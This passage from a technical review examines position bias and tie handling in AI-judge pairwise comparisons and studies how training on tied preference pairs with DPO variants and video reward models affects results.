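| UltraFeedback | 0.6089 | 0.5045 | 0.5054 | 0.5007 | 0.4998 |
| MT-Bench | 0.5206 | 0.4366 | 0.4499 | 0.4416 | 0.4363 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.6147 | 0.5286 | 0.5365 | 0.5313 | 0.5217 |

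Adding a position term lowers the log loss by 14–23%. Adding length and family as well brings a clear further gain only on Chatbot Arena.

These percentages overstate what a developer would gain. A judge's next verdict depends partly on the slots, so a model that includes the slots will predict it better even if its chatbot scores are no more accurate. In a harder test of the scores, Liu and colleagues used the score differences to predict 1,689 human votes on MT-Bench responses. The position term lowered the log loss by 1.5%, from 0.5687 to 0.5604, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. The length and family terms did not improve the predictions.

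The fourth and fifth columns show whether giving ties their own parameter improves the fit. Both models include every bias term and treat all judges as equally sensitive, but the Davidson model gives each judge a tie parameter, while the other counts ties as half-wins. The tie parameter lowers the log loss on all four datasets, by 0.1% on In-House, 0.9% on UltraFeedback, 1.0% on Chatbot Arena and 1.8% on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues give no interval for these differences.

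The comparison converts each prediction into expected points, with half a point for a tie, so it doesn't directly reward a model for predicting which verdicts will be ties. The gain may also not come from ties alone. In Davidson's model, a judge that often declares ties has a flatter curve of expected points, so separate tie parameters can partly make up for this version's lack of separate sensitivities. The full *OSCAR* model, which estimates sensitivities but counts ties as half-wins, predicts better than the Davidson version on every dataset. No version combined separate sensitivities with tie parameters. On this evidence, a separate tie parameter helps much less than a position term, at least for predicting points.

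### Effects on rankings

Some evaluators drop the judges with the lowest sensitivities. Adding a position term changed which three judges ranked lowest on three of the four datasets. On UltraFeedback, Mixtral-8x7B rose from 19th to 15th of 20 as its sensitivity increased from 0.014 to 0.604. It was also one of the three judges that had to be left out on In-House, so an adjustment that raises a judge's rank on one dataset may fail on another.

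Adding a position term also changed the ranking of chatbots on MT-Bench. GPT-4 moved from second to first, swapping places with claude-v1, and the order of all six chatbots then matched a ranking based on the human votes. This is encouraging but slight evidence, because no other chatbots changed places.

Whether position can distort a ranking depends mainly on the design of the comparisons. Liu and colleagues prove that if each judge sees every pair of chatbots equally often in both orders, leaving a small position effect b out of the model shifts the scores only in proportion to b². In an unbalanced design, the shift can be proportional to b.

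In their simulations of the unbalanced case, five simulated judges compared eight chatbots, and the wordier response came first on 85% of prompts. With 10,000 verdicts, the full model identified the best chatbot in 96 of 100 runs. The best partial correction for ranking, which adjusted for length but not position or family, did so in 12. The uncorrected model's 95% intervals for win probabilities contained the truth 55% of the time with 1,000 verdicts but only 36% with 10,000, because more data narrowed the intervals without removing the bias. The full model's intervals contained the truth 94–95% of the time, but only 83–84% when calculated as if verdicts on the same prompt were independent. The simulated judges followed the *OSCAR* model exactly and never called a tie, so these figures show that the estimates work when the model's assumptions hold.

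### When the data can reveal a position effect

*DIAL* assumes less about quality than *OSCAR* does, because it gives each judge its own score for each chatbot and so allows two judges to disagree about which is better. The log-odds that judge k prefers i to j are s_ki − s_kj plus or minus b_k. The method then estimates what the judges' scores have in common and uses a small number of human votes to adjust that shared ranking.

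Whether a judge's verdicts determine its position effect b_k depends on which chatbots it compared and the order in which it saw each pair. Suppose a judge always sees chatbot A before B and B before C, and the log-odds of choosing the first slot are 1 in both cases. These log-odds equal s_A − s_B + b_k and s_B − s_C + b_k. They fit a judge with no position effect that rates A one unit above B and B one unit above C, but they fit equally well a judge with b_k = 1 that rates all three the same. More verdicts of the same two kinds would not distinguish between these judges.

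Comparing A with C, in either order, determines b. If A comes first, the log-odds are 2 for the first judge and 1 for the second, and b is the sum of the first two log-odds minus the third. If C comes first, the scores cancel when we add all three log-odds, and the sum is 3b. Both triangles satisfy the loop condition in *DIAL* because the order effect does not cancel around them.

If each log-odds has a sampling variance of v, closing the triangle with A first gives an estimate of b with a variance of 3v, while closing it with C first gives v/3. Swapping a single pair gives v/2 from two comparisons, which is the same precision per verdict as the triangle with C first. Swapping also works when the judge's preferences don't fit a single set of scores. In the triangle with C first, a judge that truly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would look exactly like one that favours the first slot.

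The researchers queried 22 judges in both orders on responses from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, a third collection with human labels. They excluded one judge that called a tie more than half the time on every dataset, which left 21 judges and more than 410,000 verdicts. The estimated position effects varied widely in size, and some were positive while others were negative.

To see how much swapping the method needs, the researchers took the five judges whose verdicts had changed most often after a swap. They kept every verdict in one order but only 5% of the verdicts in the other. A model that pooled all the judges and ignored order then predicted held-out human votes much worse. *DIAL* stayed stable on all three datasets, even when the researchers added eight artificial judges that picked the first slot 90% of the time regardless of the responses. On Chatbot Arena, it remained stable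 even as the share of swapped verdicts fell to zero, which is possible because the judges had compared 189 of the 190 pairs of chatbots, leaving many triangles.

The researchers also simulated judges whose position effect varied from pair to pair, while the model still assumed one b per judge. The average size of b was about 0.6. When its standard deviation across pairs rose from 0 to 1, the rank correlation between the estimated and true rankings fell from about 0.97 to 0.93. A ranking that used only the 800 simulated human votes had a correlation of 0.89 with the true ranking. Assuming a constant b was still useful in this setting, where the variation was random and averaged out over many pairs. If the position effect were systematically stronger for some chatbots' responses, the errors wouldn't average out.

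*DIAL* estimates b instead of averaging the two orders because averaged verdicts generally fit no single set of scores. Averaging shrinks each gap d to g(d). For a single set of scores to fit, the shrunken gaps must still add up, so g(x + y) must equal g(x) + g(y) for the gaps in the data. Only a straight line satisfies this for all gaps, and g is curved. For small b, the shortfall d − g(d) is about (b²/2) × tanh(d/2), which at first grows in proportion to d and then levels off. If all the gaps in a dataset are small, averaging acts almost like a change of scale, and a Bradley-Terry model fits well enough even though no set of scores fits exactly.

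### Separating quality from length

Xu, Zeng and colleagues study individual answers instead of chatbots. They built pools of 30 answers to a factual question from true and false statements, so they knew the quality of each answer. In half the design, they varied the style by adding authoritative-sounding but empty phrases to some answers. Their model includes a score for each answer, a preference c for these added phrases and a position effect.

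This design identifies the position effect but not c, the log-odds the judge adds for elaboration. If the log-odds that a judge prefers an elaborate answer to a terse one are 1, the elaborate answer may be better by 1, or the two may be equally good and the judge may add 1 for elaboration. Adding δ to the score of every elaborate answer in the pool and subtracting δ from c leaves every predicted probability the same, so more comparisons cannot distinguish the two explanations. A change in scores cannot offset a change in the position effect this way, because a higher score helps an answer in both orders and a position effect helps it in only one.

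The table gives position effects for ten of the fifteen judges, estimated from pools where every pair appears in both orders. Recall is the share of the five fully correct answers that rank in the top five when the model has no bias terms.

| Judge | Pools | b | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | −2.40 | 0.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | −1.30 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | −0.84 | 0.56 |
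| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 2 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 1.08 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 1.42 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | 1.74 | 0.12 |

A judge can have a strong position effect and still rank answers accurately. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 clearly favour the first slot, yet they found all five correct answers, because every pair of answers was compared in both orders and the best answers led by wide margins. The estimates do not transfer between tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 has almost no position effect here, but *BayesJudge* estimated its effect at −2.35 for summaries.

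Balancing the order did not correct the bias toward elaborate answers. For the five competent judges that favored such answers, taking the majority over both orders gave an average recall of 0.61, the same as the model without bias terms. Correcting for elaboration raised it to 0.85. Because the comparisons do not determine c, the correction assumed that elaboration and quality are unrelated, which was true in these pools by design. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tended to be better, and the same kind of correction lowered recall from 0.52 to 0.43.

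Xu, Zeng and colleagues' remedy is to show the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content and give both the same quality score, so that quality cancels when the two are compared. If c is the effect of style and b the effect of order, the log-odds for the elaborate version are c + b when it comes first and c − b when it comes second, so their average is c. This is the swap experiment with the style changing while the content stays fixed.

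To measure how well the verdicts determine c, they moved it one unit either way from its estimate and recorded how far the best achievable log-likelihood fell. A fall of about 2 rules out a value at the 95% level. With a separate score for each version, the fall was zero for every pool, even when the number of comparisons grew 26-fold. When the two versions shared a score, it was 10.8 for pools of 8 contents and 172.7 for pools of 40. Sharing scores assumes that the two versions are equally good, which is easy to arrange when they differ only by empty phrases but is a matter of opinion when the longer one explains more.

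*OSCAR* can estimate a length term without paired versions because it scores chatbots, and a single chatbot's responses vary in length. But the estimate assumes that a chatbot's longer responses are no better than its shorter ones, apart from the judge's taste in length. The identification problem for the family term is more like the one for elaboration. If all judges and chatbots come from two model families, the same verdicts could arise because one family's chatbots are better or because the judges are biased. Adding a judge from a third family can distinguish the two explanations.

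### Averaging the orders first

Qian and colleagues use a simpler method. They average each judge's probabilities over the two orders and call the result a debiased probability. They then discard the position information and fit a Bradley-Terry model in which each judge has its own sensitivity. Their judges are eight open-weight language models with up to 9 billion parameters, and each one compares every pair of responses to a prompt in both orders.

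On SummEval, with 16 summaries for each of 100 articles, the jury's rankings had an average rank correlation with human ratings of 0.494 when all judges counted equally and 0.505 when each judge's sensitivity was estimated. On Topical-Chat, a set of dialogue responses, the correlations were 0.585 and 0.598. Estimating sensitivities requires no human labels, and it did better on both datasets than a version that used human ratings to rescale each judge's probabilities. Judges with higher estimated sensitivities produced fewer cycles and tended to agree more with people.

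Within each pair, the average over the two orders favours the response that the judge would prefer without a position effect, even if the size of that effect differs from pair to pair. A model with one position term b per judge assumes that these differences don't matter. Averaging also avoids the risk of an infinite estimate for the position term, because there is no such term to estimate. But averaging requires the judge to see every pair twice, while a position model can work with many pairs shown once.

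The main objection is that a fit of this kind can give too little weight to judges with large position effects. It weights each judge's averaged preferences in proportion to the judge's estimated sensitivity, which averaging has multiplied by about 1 − D². For bare verdicts with independent errors, the best weight near equal quality is proportional to the sensitivity before averaging. A judge with D = 0.7 would therefore get about half the weight it should have relative to an unbiased judge. If all the judges have similar position effects, their weights shrink by similar factors and the ranking hardly changes.

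Nobody has shown that averaging the orders reduces accuracy much. Qian and colleagues average them before every Bradley-Terry fit they compare, so we can't tell from their results how a position term would have performed. Liu and colleagues measured how averaging affects sensitivities but did not compare the resulting chatbot ranking with human votes.

Qian and colleagues also tested whether to keep the averaged probability or only the winner. For the full jury on SummEval, keeping probabilities gave better rankings (0.494 against 0.473). For single judges, keeping only the winner was better in six of eight cases, though often by a small margin. They attribute this to probabilities that contradict each other across pairs. A pipeline with one small judge might therefore gain little from storing fractional labels, even though they preserve more of the judge's output.

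### From rankings to single labels

All four studies evaluate their methods by rankings or predicted votes, not by training a model on the corrected labels. They also had far more verdicts per score than a labelling pipeline does. On MT-Bench, each chatbot's score in *OSCAR* is based on about 3,200 verdicts. The studies of individual responses are closer to a labelling pipeline, but each answer in Xu, Zeng and colleagues' pools was still compared 58 times, and each summary in Qian and colleagues' data was compared 30 times per judge.

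A chatbot's score is also weak evidence about a particular response. *DIAL* shows that the problem arises even for whole types of prompt. When the judges' consensus was a single ranking for all prompts, it failed a statistical test against human votes on non-English prompts in every usable split of the data, while a consensus fitted only to those prompts never failed the test.

The position effect is the part of these models that could apply to single labels, because a developer can estimate it from many pairs. Suppose b = 2 and one of two responses is better by 1, with each equally likely to be the better one. A response that wins from the first slot then has a 57% chance of being the better one, while a response that wins from the second slot has an 85% chance, because it won despite its position. A pipeline that stores only the winner gives both labels the same weight. The estimate of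 b would have to come from similar prompts and the same instructions, given how much Haiku's position effect changed between tasks.

When bare verdicts from the two orders contradict each other, knowing the position effect b helps determine how strongly the contradiction suggests a tie, but not which response is better. For a judge with no position effect and independent errors, a contradiction is 42% as likely when the gap is 2 as when the responses are equal. For a judge with b = 3, it is 80% as likely, so the contradiction is only weak evidence of equal quality. Swap-and-draw would record a tie for both judges.

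## Training runs that include tied pairs

Developers who use DPO often discard pairs of similar quality. Chen and colleagues note that Llama 3's developers kept only pairs in which one response was clearly better, and that Qwen2's developers paired the responses a reward model scored highest and lowest. Since 2024, several groups have trained models on near-equal pairs to see whether discarding them loses anything useful. Most of these groups did not use AI verdicts, but their results are still relevant to how a pipeline should handle ties.

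### Near-equal translations and summaries

Chen and colleagues built their tied pairs from translation scores. For each Chinese sentence, the language model BLOOMZ-mt-7b produced 32 English translations, and BLEURT, an automatic metric, scored each one against a human translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores, out of 496 possible pairs, formed a tied pair, so half of the training pairs were ties. They built a smaller French-English dataset, with about 800 pairs, in the same way.

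The summarization data had a human choice for every pair, so Chen and colleagues had to create the ties themselves. They first trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on all the data. Then, for each prompt, they relabelled the pair with the smallest reward gap under this model as a tie, which made about 15% of the pairs ties. Next they reversed the human choice in every tied pair and trained with DPO again. The new model beat human-written summaries 60.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the model trained on the original labels. This difference is well within chance for 256 test prompts, so the human choices on these pairs evidently had little effect on what the model learned.

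They trained ordinary DPO twice, once on the clear pairs alone and once on all pairs, with the slightly better response in each tied pair labelled as the winner. They also trained two new versions on all pairs, DPO-RK and DPO-D, which replace the Bradley-Terry likelihood with the Rao-Kupper and Davidson likelihoods. They set the tie parameters without tuning, so that equally good responses tie half the time.

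The table gives the best score from each method, with the KL divergence from the reference model in brackets. When several runs share the best score, it shows the one with the lowest divergence. It leaves out runs whose translations were more than 1.5 times too long, because BLEURT sometimes gives high scores to long, repetitive text.

| Training | Chinese-English, BLEURT | French-English, BLEURT | Summaries, win rate |
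|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 74.8 | 37.5% |
| DPO, clear pairs | 67.1 (29) | 76.5 (11) | 71.5% (57) |
| DPO, all pairs | 66.6 (18) | 76.4 (9) | 69.5% (71) |
| DPO-RK, all pairs | 67.1 (12) | 76.6 (13) | 68.0% (12) |
| DPO-D, all pairs | 67.1 (13) | 76.6 (10) | 71.5% (54) |

Adding ties to ordinary DPO slightly lowered the best score on every task. On Chinese-English, it removed half a point from a gain of 5.5. The new versions avoided most of this loss, and on Chinese-English they matched the best score while staying much closer to the reference model.

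It is less certain that ordinary DPO on clear pairs could not do the same. Its Chinese-English score was still at its maximum at β = 1.55, the largest value Chen and colleagues tried, so a larger β might have given the same score at a lower divergence. They also used a single random seed, and individual runs are noisy. DPO-D's divergence on this task rose from 17 to 27 as β went from 0.4 to 0.6, although a larger β should lower it.

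### The push from a win and the pull from a tie

The three losses have different gradients with respect to the reward gap d. In ordinary DPO, a win widens the gap with strength σ(−d). A tied pair labeled as a win widens it just as strongly, and no term in the loss narrows it.

DPO-RK increases the gap d with strength σ(α − d) after a win and shrinks it with strength σ(α + d) − σ(α − d) after a tie. The strength after a tie is zero when d is zero and close to 1 when d is very large.

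DPO-D is gentler. With ν = 2, the value Chen and colleagues use, its push simplifies to σ(−d/2) and its pull to ½ − σ(−d/2), which never exceeds one half.

The simplification reveals something about the experiment. With ν = 2, the sum of the three odds in Davidson's model is a perfect square:

e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2 = (e^(d/4) + e^(−d/4))².

The probability of a win is therefore σ(d/2)², and the probability of a tie is 2σ(d/2)σ(−d/2). Taking negative logarithms gives the losses

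win: −2 log σ(d/2)

tie: −log σ(d/2) − log σ(−d/2) − log 2.

Apart from the constant, these are exactly twice the ordinary DPO losses for labels of 1 and ½, with d/2 in place of d. The gap d is proportional to β, so halving d is the same as halving β. DPO-D with β = 0.8 is therefore ordinary DPO with β = 0.4 and every tie labelled ½, apart from the factor of two. That factor hardly matters because these runs use RMSProp, which divides each gradient by a running average of its size.

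This equivalence makes it possible to compare three treatments of the same ties at the same β. The last column uses the DPO-D run whose β is twice the value in the first column.

| Task and ordinary β | Ties dropped | Ties labelled as wins | Ties labelled ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English, 0.2 | 66.2 (68) | 66.6 (36) | 67.1 (17) |
| Chinese-English, 0.3 | 66.4 (63) | 66.6 (26) | 66.9 (27) |
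| Chinese-English, 0.4 | 66.4 (56) | 66.6 (18) | 67.1 (13) |
| Chinese-English, 0.5 | 66.5 (51) | 66.4 (15) | 67.0 (10) |
| Summaries, 0.025 | 67.9% (97) | 63.7% (88) | 64.8% (82) |
| Summaries, 0.05 | 70.3% (60) | 63.3% (35) | 71.5% (54) |
| Summaries, 0.1 | 62.5% (27) | 57.4% (17) | 66.0% (39) |

In all seven rows, labelling ties as one half did better than naming a winner. On Chinese-English, it also did better than dropping the ties, by 0.5 to 0.9 points, but only at the same β. Dropping the ties and raising β to 1.2 or more also gives 67.1, so much of the benefit is probably extra restraint that a higher β could supply. On summaries, the differences between dropping the ties and labelling them one half are small enough to be due to chance.

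Adding ties therefore did harm mainly because they were labeled as wins. A pipeline could avoid this harm without a new likelihood. DPO-RK, which has no such equivalent, did about as well as DPO-D. At a divergence of about 12.5, their win rates on summaries were 68.0% and 67.6%.

The new versions were less reliable on the small French-English dataset. As β rose from 0.5 to 1.2, DPO-RK's translations grew from 1.2 to nearly 1.6 times the proper length, and one DPO-D run produced translations more than four times the proper length. BLEURT scores barely changed in either case. On COMET, another automatic metric, the longest DPO-RK translations scored slightly below those of the untrained model.

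### Confidence about pairs with no clear winner

Dropping ties can make a model overconfident about tied pairs, which the translation scores do not show. Chen and colleagues built clear and tied pairs from another set of Chinese sentences and measured the reward gaps that each trained model gave them. With β = 1, the model trained only on clear pairs gave tied pairs gaps with a standard deviation of 7.9, not much less than the 11.1 for clear pairs. A gap of 7.9 means odds of about 2,700 to 1, a near-certain preference between translations that the metric scored almost equally. The standard deviation for tied pairs was 2.7 after ordinary DPO on all pairs, 2.4 after DPO-D and 1.7 after DPO-RK.

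They also used the gaps to classify each pair as clear or tied, where random guessing would be right half the time. With β = 0.1, the model trained on clear pairs was right 60% or 65% of the time, depending on the classification rule, compared with 73% for DPO-RK and 74% for DPO-D. A policy can translate well without this ability, but overconfidence matters more in a reward model, because a large reward gap will steer reinforcement learning whether or not it reflects a difference in quality.

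### Ties declared by Llama and Qwen

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* is the only one of these studies that used language models to label ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu prompted Llama3-70B and Qwen2-72B to judge whether the two responses were equally good in each of the more than 160,000 human-labelled pairs in HH-RLHF. Llama labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen labelled 3,553, or about 0.5% and 2%. Voters on Chatbot Arena choose a tie 30–40% of the time, so a direct yes-or-no question seems to produce very few ties.

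They then fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on mixtures of tied and untied pairs, once with ordinary DPO and once with a Rao-Kupper loss they call TDPO. One of the two large models labelled the ties and the other judged the results. TDPO's win rate against DPO rose with the share of ties in the data and was well above 50% when every pair was a tie. With Llama as labeller and Qwen as judge, TDPO won more than half the time whenever ties made up over 20% of the data. The results were slightly weaker with the roles reversed, perhaps because Qwen's labels used a looser standard for ties.

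Training TDPO on ties alone leaves the model unchanged, because DPO normally starts from the reference model, where every reward gap is zero, and the Rao-Kupper loss has zero gradient on a tie whose gap is zero. The high win rate of this run therefore shows that ordinary DPO made the model worse when it trained on human choices between responses that Llama or Qwen labeled as ties. That is a reason not to train on such pairs as wins, but it isn't evidence that a model learns anything useful from ties.

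Liu, Ge and Zhu also tested their correction for datasets without ties. The correction enlarges the current reward gap before computing the ordinary loss. It depends on θ = e^α, and θ = 1 gives plain DPO. They trained Pythia-160M on HH-RLHF and measured how often it ranked the response people chose higher.

| θ | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.3% | 55.8% | 60.4% | 59.6% |

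All four published accuracies are whole multiples of 1/240, to four decimal places. The test set therefore probably contained only 240 pairs. If so, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, and the 7-point gain could be due to chance. With Pythia-2.8B and θ = 5, the corrected model beat plain DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons with Llama as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen.

If the gain is real, a better choice of β could explain it. With θ = 5, the correction multiplies small gaps by 1.8, which has nearly the same effect as raising β from 0.1 to 0.18. Liu, Ge and Zhu tested only β = 0.1.

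### Ties in video reward models

The best data on human ties come from video generation. For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hired professional annotators to compare 182,000 pairs of generated videos on visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt, allowing a tie on each. Their reward model, VideoReward, uses the Rao-Kupper likelihood with θ = 5, which implies that two equally good videos tie two thirds of the time.

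The VideoReward team trained the same network with the Bradley-Terry and Rao-Kupper losses and compared the reward gaps on validation pairs. The Bradley-Terry version gave large gaps to many pairs that the annotators had called ties. The Rao-Kupper version kept the gaps for ties near zero and still separated the clear wins and losses. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues found for constructed ties. All the later video training used VideoReward, the Rao-Kupper version, so those runs don't show whether the tie likelihood produced better videos.

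The test results also indicate how common human ties can be. When a test counts ties as a third outcome, each reward model gets its own threshold for how small a score gap counts as a tie. Three earlier reward models and a random baseline all score about 59% on motion quality, almost certainly because they score highest when every pair is called a tie. If so, people called ties on about 59% of the motion comparisons and about 47% of the visual quality comparisons. VideoReward scores 66.0% on motion, only 7 points better than calling every pair a tie.

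*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used the simpler method of labelling ties one half, and tested its effect on the trained generator. Annotators judged each video on its own, marking it pass or fail for physical plausibility and deformed bodies. A passing video paired with a failing one counted as a win for the passing video, even if the two came from different prompts, and two passing videos counted as a tie. Two failing videos did not count as a tie, because one may be far more deformed than the other. VideoReward's data include ties between two bad videos, but an annotator compared those videos directly.

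Lian and colleagues then used each reward model to train HunyuanVideo, a video generator, with reinforcement learning. The last two columns give the generator's scores on two outside measures, the VBench2 benchmark's human fidelity score and VideoReward's motion score.

| Reward model's training data | Reward model accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 0.843 | −0.10 |
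| Wins only | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| Wins, and ties labelled ½ | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.33 |

Adding ties barely changed the reward model's accuracy but more than doubled the generator's improvement in human fidelity. Lian and colleagues explain that training on wins alone requires every passing video to score above every failing one, but does not restrict how the passing videos score relative to each other. The reward model can therefore give a few passing videos very high scores for an irrelevant feature, which the generator then learns to produce. Ties between passing videos penalise these differences in score.

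The training algorithm generates several videos for each prompt, then subtracts the group's mean reward from each video's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so shrinking all rewards equally would change nothing. The ties must have changed the shape of the reward distribution, and the best videos in each group did stand out less when the reward model was trained on ties.

Another run by Lian and colleagues shows that compressing rewards does not always help. When they added a loss that trained the reward model to classify videos as pass or fail, its accuracy again stayed near 78%, but the generator's motion score fell to 0.12. Three reward models with accuracies within a percentage point of each other produced motion scores of 0.12, 0.17 and 0.33. Labelling rules that lead to similar reward model accuracy may therefore still produce quite different policies. They report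 no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of this range is due to chance.

A stronger video reward model adds little evidence about ties. In *Reward Lightning*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) name a Bradley-Terry loss with ties as their objective and reach 72.2% accuracy on VideoReward's benchmark with ties counted, against VideoReward's 61.3%. But the final loss in their main text contains only win terms, and they don't compare it with a version that models ties. Their model also uses different data and a much larger network than VideoReward. Accuracy fell to 62.2% when they removed a cap on the reward gaps of easy pairs, such as a real video against a generated one.

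### Dropping ties or labelling them one half

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, compared these two treatments, with five random seeds for each. Their models predict the next state of a small game, such as where a box ends up when an agent pushes it, and are not language models or reward models. A program compares two predictions with the true next state and labels the closer one as preferred. Two predictions tie if they are equally far from that state. The model learns from these preferences through a Bradley-Terry loss that uses each prediction's log-probability in place of its reward.

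The table shows the prediction error after 10,000 labels, with 95% intervals. The pairs came from states chosen either at random or because the model was uncertain about them.

| Game | Choice of states | Ties dropped | Ties labelled ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Random | 0.023 ± 0.002 | 0.021 ± 0.001 |
| Maze | Uncertain | 0.022 ± 0.002 | 0.022 ± 0.001 |
| Sliding tiles | Random | 1.26 ± 0.03 | 1.27 ± 0.02 |
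| Sliding tiles | Uncertain | 1.32 ± 0.07 | 1.27 ± 0.07 |
| Sokoban | Random | 0.115 ± 0.025 | 0.086 ± 0.018 |
| Sokoban | Uncertain | 0.078 ± 0.020 | 0.085 ± 0.025 |

Including ties had no consistent effect. The largest difference was a 25% lower error with ties on Sokoban, which was just short of statistical significance and disappeared when the model chose uncertain states. Bhamidipaty and colleagues continued to drop ties by default.

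The absence of an effect may not generalize to other kinds of ties. In a game with a limited number of possible states, many ties are probably pairs of identical predictions. Their probabilities are equal whatever the model learns, so a label of one half has no effect on training. But a reward model can give very different rewards to two different responses of equal merit, and training on a tie between them can reduce that difference.

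### Testing reward models on equally correct answers

RewardBench 2, a benchmark that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, includes a Ties subset of questions with several equally correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and it should give similar scores to correct answers such as red and green.

One part of the score checks whether all the correct answers outrank all the incorrect ones, and another checks whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers "red" and "green" rewards of 5 and 2, and gives a wrong answer 1. The ranking is right, but the gap between the two correct answers is 3, while the gap between "green" and the wrong answer is only 1. Training a policy on these rewards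 would favor "red" over "green" more strongly than "green" over the wrong answer.

Multiplying all the rewards by a constant does not change either comparison, so a model can't pass by making all its rewards small. The subset is therefore suitable for testing labelling rules that stretch or shrink the reward scale. It would not detect every fault, because its correct answers are short and clearly equal, and a position effect does the most damage to pairs with a small but real difference.

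### Judges trained to ignore the order

A developer can also try to remove the position effect from the judge before it produces any labels. Researchers at Meta took this approach with J1 (2025), a judge trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it gives a verdict. The training data include each pair in both orders, and the judge earns one of its rewards only if it picks the correct response both times.

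That condition stops the judge from earning the reward with a consistent but irrelevant rule, such as always choosing the longer response. But training then improves accuracy and consistency together, so gains in both do not show that one caused the other.

The way researchers measure accuracy can also make consistency look more valuable than it is. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 60% of pairs, wrong in both on 10% and inconsistent on 30%. If it always picks a winner, it is right in exactly one order on each inconsistent pair, so its accuracy on single verdicts is 75%. Now suppose training makes it pick a response arbitrarily in each inconsistent pair and stick to that choice in both orders, and that these choices are right half the time. Its consistency rises from 70% to 100%, and the share of pairs it gets right in both orders rises from 60% to 75%. But its accuracy on single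 verdicts is still 75%, and it is no better at judging quality.

A consistency-trained judge could even be worse for labelling than the original. Its arbitrary choices would pass every swap test and enter the training data as confident wins, whereas the original judge's contradictions at least made the problem detectable. A useful report on such a judge would therefore give its accuracy on single verdicts before and after training, with the order balanced.

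### The comparison nobody has published

No published experiment appears to apply swap-and-draw, swap-and-drop and swap-and-average to the same AI verdicts and compare the resulting models. The experiments described here come closest, but their ties come from different sources. Chen and colleagues derived ties from automatic scores, Lian and colleagues from pass marks, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues from distances to a known truth. Annotators declared the ties for VideoReward. Only Liu, Ge and Zhu got ties from language models, and they did not report swapping the order.

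These differences limit how far the results apply to swap-and-draw. A constructed tie pairs two responses that are close on some measure, but a judge with a strong position effect produces many draws between responses of clearly different quality. With such a judge, the benefits that Chen et al. and Lian et al. found for half labels might shrink or reverse.

A direct test would not be expensive by the standards of this field. A developer would collect probabilities from one judge in both orders, build the three sets of labels from them, and train the same starting model on each set, with several seeds and a separately tuned β. Repeating the test with judges that have weak and strong position effects would show whether the best rule depends on the judge, as the theory predicts. If the developer also recorded each response's slot, a fourth run could use the original verdicts with a position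 term in the loss.
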